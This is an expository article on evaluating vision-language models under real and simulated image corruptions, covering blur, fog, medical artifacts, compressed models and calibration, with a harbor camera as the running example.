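Choosing between two models requires only that their scores rank them correctly. If simulated fog lowers both models' accuracy by ten points more than real fog does, both scores are wrong, but the better model still ranks first. Whether a model was trained on foggy images, the issue behind LAION-C, matters here mainly for conditions that nobody has tested.

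### Real and simulated motion blur

The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* compares MLLM-IC's simulated motion blur with real blur. The researchers added level 2 simulated blur to 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a data set that also contains photographs with real blur. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the three collections. The last column gives the square root of the FID because FID behaves like a squared distance.

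| Collections compared | FID | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Real blur and simulated blur | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 | 4.8 |
| Sharp and simulated blur | 26.8 | 5.2 |

The supplement calls this study preliminary but concludes that synthetic corruptions approximate real ones faithfully. The distances support a weaker conclusion. If real and simulated blur changed the embeddings in unrelated ways, the FID between them would be roughly the sum of their FIDs from the sharp photographs (22.9 + 26.8, or about 50). It is only 15.9, so the two kinds of blur have a lot in common. But measured by the square root of FID, the photographs with real blur are only about 17% closer to those with simulated blur than to the sharp ones (4.0 against 4.8).

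Simulated blur at level 2 also moved the photographs slightly further from the sharp ones than real blur did, so a weaker setting might have matched better. The comparison covers one corruption at one level, and no model answered questions about the pictures, so it can't show whether real and simulated blur reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount. It also provides no evidence about fog or rain.

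Two older results do concern accuracy, but they appear to disagree. As mentioned earlier, Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that gains on simulated corruptions often don't carry over to natural shifts. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and others reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that networks ranked in a similar order on ImageNet-C's blurs and on a set of naturally blurry photographs. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they come mostly from networks trained on ImageNet before models like CLIP became common.

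The two results are compatible because blur was not the main difference in Taori's natural shifts. A network's accuracy on simulated blur can predict its accuracy on real blur without predicting its accuracy on a new set of photographs. The harbor therefore has reason to give more weight to results for the specific corruptions that affect its camera images than to a general robustness score.

### RWIC-VQA

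In 2026, Qiu and colleagues introduced RWIC-VQA, a test with 1,153 multiple-choice questions that uses only photographs with real noise, blur, rain, snow or haze. The photographs come from seven public collections for research on image restoration, and some show water droplets.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, which are about such things as the main object, its position, its color or the text in the picture. If a collection had a clean photograph of the same scene, GPT-4o received that too. People then checked every question and corrected the mistakes, which were often in questions about counting and relations.

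Qiu and colleagues report that ST-CD, their method of correcting answers with an edge drawing and a jigsaw of the picture, consistently helped on the real rain, haze and snow as well as on simulated corruptions. The benefit of at least one remedy therefore seems to carry over to real damage. This doesn't show that simulated scores predict real ones, because a method that improved answers about all pictures would also have helped on both.

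RWIC-VQA measures accuracy on damaged pictures, but it can't always show how much the damage lowered that accuracy. Many photographs of snow have no matching clear-weather photograph, and an easy scene in snow may produce a higher score than a hard one in sunshine. The scores may also understate the effect of real damage, because when GPT-4o wrote questions from the damaged picture alone, they could cover only details it could still detect. The test is also small. If each of the five kinds of damage has about 230 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about three points, which is too large to rank rain against haze unless their scores differ substantially.

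The harbor could make a better comparison by using a fixed camera to photograph the same berths on clear and foggy days, then adding simulated fog to the clear photographs with software. If each of several models loses about as much accuracy in simulated fog as in real fog, the authority can use simulated fog to judge later models. If the losses differ but the models rank in the same order, simulated fog is still good enough for choosing between models. About 400 labeled photographs in real fog would be enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within five percentage points, provided they come from many different days, since 400 from one foggy morning would give a much less precise estimate.

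### How much each condition counts

Overall accuracy in use is a weighted average,

$$A=\sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of images taken in condition $c$ and $a_c$ is the accuracy on those images. Suppose fog affects 2% of the harbor's images and the authority has two models to choose from:

| | Clear | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 75% | 50% | 74.5% |
| Model Q | 73% | 65% | 72.8% |

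P's overall accuracy is 0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 50% = 74.5%. Fog lowers it by only half a point, even though accuracy on the foggy images falls by 25 points. Fog also comes in spells, so people at the harbor would notice mornings when half the names were wrong rather than a slightly worse year.

P has the better average as long as fog affects less than about 12% of the images. But if a mistake in fog does more than about six and a half times as much harm as one in clear weather, Q is the better choice even when fog affects only 2% of the images. A published average isn't enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on the harbor's weather and on how much harm mistakes do there.

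ImageNet-C's average includes no clear images and gives frosted glass the same weight as fog, although a harbor camera, for example, rarely films through frosted glass.

The formula also assumes that $a_c$ is measured on the kind of images that occur in condition $c$. Corruption suites apply the same fog to every picture, whatever it shows. In use, corruption is often correlated with the subject. Motion blur, for example, is more common when the subject moves fast. Corruptions also occur together, as in night photographs, which are both dark and noisy.

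Combined corruptions can lower accuracy far more than an average over single corruptions suggests, and their order matters. When Qiu and colleagues applied two corruptions to each picture, LLaVA's accuracy was 49.5% for the pair they list as noise plus blur and 25.1% for blur plus noise. If the labels give the order of the steps, the gap probably arises because blurring a noisy picture smooths away some of the noise, while noise added after blur stays at full strength. Blur followed by noise, the harder order, would then also be the more realistic one, because in a real camera motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

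### Six fields of use

The best model can also change with the field. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compared three contrastive models in six fields. For each field, GPT-4o read a description and chose suitable corruptions from a fixed list, such as rain for driving and clouds for satellite images. The researchers repeated this ten times and kept the corruptions it chose in most runs.

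The table gives accuracy on clean images and mean corruption error (mCE). Accuracy is averaged over classes so that common classes don't dominate, and mCE is scaled so that CLIP's ViT-L/14 scores 100.

| Task | CLIP, clean | SigLIP, clean | ALIGN, clean | SigLIP, mCE | ALIGN, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users (4 classes) | 74% | 80% | 86% | 109 | 105 |
| Dishes of food | 86% | 53% | 65% | 221 | 192 |
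| Factory items | 80% | 71% | 80% | 116 | 116 |
| Types of medical image | 97% | 59% | 71% | 342 | 264 |
| Facial expressions | 60% | 58% | 65% | 114 | 120 |
| Satellite scenes | 85% | 76% | 75% | 177 | 175 |

CLIP had the lowest error under corruption in all six fields, but its lead ranged from a few percent to a factor of more than three. On driving images, ALIGN made about half as many errors as CLIP when the images were clean (14% against 26%), but slightly more when they were corrupted. Someone who chose a model for a car by its accuracy in clear weather would have picked ALIGN, which did slightly worse in bad conditions.

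The ranking of CLIP versions also changed between fields. ViT-B/32 had 16% less error under corruption than the reference ViT-L/14 on driving images, but 51% more on food. ResNet-101 did better than the same reference on factory items, with an mCE of 83, but worse on medical images, with an mCE of 161. Both the images and the corruptions differ between fields, so these results can't show which caused the change.

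A score is evidence about the exact version of a model that the researchers ran. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 with and without QuickGELU, a function inside the network that OpenAI used when it trained CLIP. On clean medical images, the version with QuickGELU scored 97% and the version without it scored 85%. If both versions use the same trained weights, which seems likely, a software setting caused the 12-point difference.

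The six tasks are narrower than the names of their fields suggest. The medical task is to tell a mammogram from a knee X-ray, and the factory task is to name an item, not to find a defect in it. High scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how well a classifier would do at diagnosis or inspection.

Koddenbrock and colleagues also use a measure that needs no correct labels. The label flip probability is the share of images for which a corruption changes the model's answer:

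$$\mathrm{FP}=\mathbb{P}\big(f(c(x))\ne f(x)\big)$$

A harbor could calculate the flip probability, which is how often a classifier's answer changes, from its own unlabeled photographs. Ordinary accuracy can't fall by more than this probability, because a correct answer has to change to become wrong. But answers can also change without lowering accuracy, since a wrong answer can change to a right one or to another wrong one. On driving images, ALIGN changed its answers 9% less often than CLIP but still had the higher error under corruption. The correlation between flips and accuracy was close to −1 in most cases, but only about −0.8 for CLIP on driving images and faces. Flips are a good early warning, but the harbor would still need some labeled images to know the accuracy.

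### Medical images

General corruption suites leave out some damage found in medical images, such as streaks from metal implants and ghost images from a patient's movement. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested five medical models on five kinds of image and found severe losses under corruption.

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an image showed disease. They used three kinds of images, 200 of each, half from healthy people, and added noise, movement, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two medical models, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. All the general models they tested are now well behind the best available.

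"Weak" artifacts left the image readable. The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages, with 50% as the accuracy of guessing.

| Image | Accuracy, unaltered | Relative change, weak artifacts | Accuracy, weak artifacts | Share of the advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 62% | 85% |
| Retinal scan (OCT) | 60.2% | −9.1% | 55% | 47% |
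| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 54% | 39% |

A relative loss of 10% matters because the models were only ten points more accurate than a coin toss on unaltered images. On chest X-rays, they lost more than half of that margin. These shares are rough because refusals to answer counted as errors. BiomedCLIP was the most accurate model on unaltered X-rays at 76.0%, but weak noise reduced its accuracy to 46.6%, a drop that an average across image types would hide.

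Some artifacts raised accuracy. Cropping brain scans raised one Claude version's accuracy by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed empty background. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same kind of scan by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o refused fewer questions about the altered scans, in which case little of the gain came from detecting the tumor better.

The same study also tested models on real photographs of the retina, 100 of good quality and 100 with artifacts that left them poor but readable. Most models were less accurate on the poor ones, and MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower. This agrees with the direction of the simulated results, but the two groups show different eyes, so some of the difference may come from harder cases among the poor photographs.

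Models that are accurate on clean medical images can also lose much of that accuracy when the images are corrupted. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about medical images, using 12 general corruptions and 28 specific to medicine, and applied only those that suited each kind of image. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, so it was much more accurate than Gemini on the corrupted images. MedGemma lost 3.1 points.

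Gemini's loss should be checked before anyone relies on it. Together with the other two losses, it implies an average loss of at least nine points across the five models, unless one of the remaining two gained accuracy, but the paper reports about eight points for the most damaging corruptions. The two figures probably cover different models or severities. Refusals or replies that the scoring could not parse might also explain part of Gemini's drop, which no other model matched.

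In the same study, 9 of the 15 corruptions most harmful to models that outline organs and tumors were specific to medical images. A hospital that tested such a model only with ImageNet-C's corruptions would have missed those nine.

Further training can change a model's robustness. Cui and colleagues trained MedGemma to mark the location of a finding, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The model's accuracy was 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on corrupted ones. Among the models that draw outlines, those trained with LoRA lost almost twice as much performance as those with all their weights trained. But Imam and colleagues found that a similar method with a few training examples improved robustness. The studies used different tasks and models, so their findings don't directly conflict. A hospital that adapts a model to its own images can't assume that the original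 model's robustness score still applies.

### Compressed models on small devices

A harbor camera may have to run its model on a small chip, which usually requires a smaller model or one stored with less precise numbers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* compares SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. After mild blur, each model was still right on 97 of the 100 test pictures that both had handled correctly.

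The paper also tested the uncompressed Qwen model on the same pictures. It was right on 97 both before and after blur, which the paper takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. The choice of pictures weakens that conclusion, because the compressed model had been right on all 100 before blur and its score could only stay the same or fall. The uncompressed model started with three errors, so correcting any of them after blur could offset new ones. The conclusion also rests on a difference of only three pictures.

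The blur was weaker than its stated spread of two pixels, because a grid of 5 × 5 pixels cuts off the tails of the bell curve and leaves a spread of about 1.3 pixels. The result suggests that neither model's accuracy drops sharply under very slight blur on easy pictures, but it can't show how they would do in conditions that degrade a harbor camera's images.

To judge whether an average applies to its own use, the authority needs a log of how often each condition and combination of conditions occurs, and the model's accuracy in each on its own kind of image. It should test the exact model it will install, after any compression or further training. It should also sample rare conditions deliberately, because a random sample may contain too few of them. If 2% of images are foggy, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 foggy images, and an accuracy near 50% on those would have a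 standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Calibration

A model that loses 25 points in fog can still be useful if it shows which answers to distrust. One way is through confidence. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

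$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of all answers, and the last part is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose model P names ships in 100 clear photographs and 100 foggy ones:

| Weather | Confidence | Photographs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
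| Clear | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Clear | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Fog | 90% | 40 | 24 |
| Fog | 60% | 60 | 26 |

In clear weather, the model's accuracy matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. In fog, it gives 40% of its answers with 90% confidence and is right on 60% of them. It gives the rest with 60% confidence and is right on 43% of them. Weighting the gap between confidence and accuracy by the share of answers at each level gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.17, or about 0.22. Average confidence fell by only 3 points, from 75% to 72%, while accuracy fell by 25 points.

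If the harbor authority accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence, nine in ten of the accepted names are right in clear weather, but only six in ten are right in fog. A threshold chosen in clear weather would therefore be unreliable in fog, when the authority most needs it.

Besides being calibrated, a model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gave every foggy photograph 50% confidence and was right on half of them would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the wrong answers.

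### CLIP's confidence under natural shifts

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* measured the calibration of 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other classifiers. The CLIP models' calibration depended on their training data, although earlier, smaller studies had described CLIP as well calibrated. Models trained on one collection of 80 million LAION images were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also increased calibration error on all the test sets.

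Temperature scaling, a simple correction, improved calibration a great deal. It replaces the temperature $\tau$ in the softmax with a value that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labeled images. It doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. The researchers chose $\tau$ on half of ImageNet's validation images, then tested the models on the other half and on shifted images. After the correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the others, and the improvement carried over to the shifted images.

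That is encouraging for anyone whose labeled images all come from clear weather. But the test used natural shifts, such as drawings, sketches and photographs that other networks get wrong, and did not measure calibration in fog or under contrast loss. Corruption pulls CLIP's image embeddings together, which should lower its confidence to some extent even without correction. Checking whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does requires labeled images with the same corruption.

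### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Generative models can also give their confidence in words. Borszukovszki and others prompted GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to give their confidence about corrupted images. The models' confidence estimates got worse as corruption increased, and the models were overconfident in most of the experiments. All three are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to test them.

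Another source of confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the words of its reply. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* measured this for its two small-device models in 2026, on 2,000 questions and 2,000 captions:

| | SmolVLM2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, questions | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| Calibration error, questions | 0.228 | 0.443 |
| Accuracy, captions | 92.2% | 91.0% |
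| Calibration error, captions | 0.431 | 0.087 |
| Average calibration error | 0.329 | 0.265 |

Qwen's average confidence on the questions was 99.9%, and all 2,000 of its answers fell in the top bin. A threshold low enough to accept most of the right answers would also accept most of the wrong ones. SmolVLM2 had the opposite problem with captions. Its confidence was mostly between 37% and 63%, although the scoring counted 92% of its captions as right. That scoring was generous, since a caption needed to share only one content word with the reference.

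Qwen has the lower average calibration error, but SmolVLM2's confidence is more useful on the questions because it varies. No single threshold would suit both tasks, and the average doesn't show this either. The paper measured confidence only on clean pictures, so its results show that confidence can be uninformative even without corruption. Sui and colleagues did track uncertainty under corruption, using Bench-C.

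### Warnings that an image is unreadable

A model can also reply that the image is too poor to judge. Cheng and colleagues tested this with artifacts so strong that, by their account, nobody could classify the image reliably. On average, the models reported poor quality for 19.4% of the brain scans, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the chest X-rays.

These averages probably make the models look worse than they were, because they include rotated images. It isn't clear that a model should have given a warning when only the orientation had changed. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise and none of those with strong rotation.

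How often a model warned about image damage depended heavily on its version and the prompt. On brain scans with strong movement artifacts, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a warning for 82.5%, the October version for 62.9% and GPT-4o for 23.0%. When the prompt allowed only a category as an answer, the October version's rate fell from 62.9% to 5.1%. A harbor system that accepts only a ship's name would suppress warnings in the same way.

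Scoring can also discourage models from warning about poor images. As on DriveBench, a reply that reported a poor image was marked wrong if the image was readable. This may explain part of MedGemma's large loss on the poor retinal photographs. MedGemma was also the best at recognizing real photographs that specialists had marked as ungradable, flagging 78% of them. If it flags photographs too readily, including readable ones, that would both lower its accuracy and raise its detection rate. Judging a model's warnings therefore requires its false alarm rate on readable images.

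A written explanation is not a dependable warning either. When prompted to think step by step, MedGemma gave reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in 20.4% of cases on unaltered chest X-rays and 42.7% on X-rays with weak movement artifacts. Checking for such contradictions might catch some failures, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the contradictory answers were wrong more often.

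None of these studies tests the strongest models of December 2026, so the harbor authority would have to run its own tests of a model's warnings. It could choose a confidence threshold using one set of real clear and foggy photographs, then try it on another. For each kind of weather, it needs to measure the share of photographs the model answers, the accuracy of those answers and the share of readable photographs the model rejects.

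The number of photographs needed for a test depends on how rare errors have to be. If 300 accepted answers in fog contain no mistakes, the true error rate for such answers is probably below 1%. A model that accepts 40% of foggy photographs would need about 750 of them to produce 300 accepted answers.
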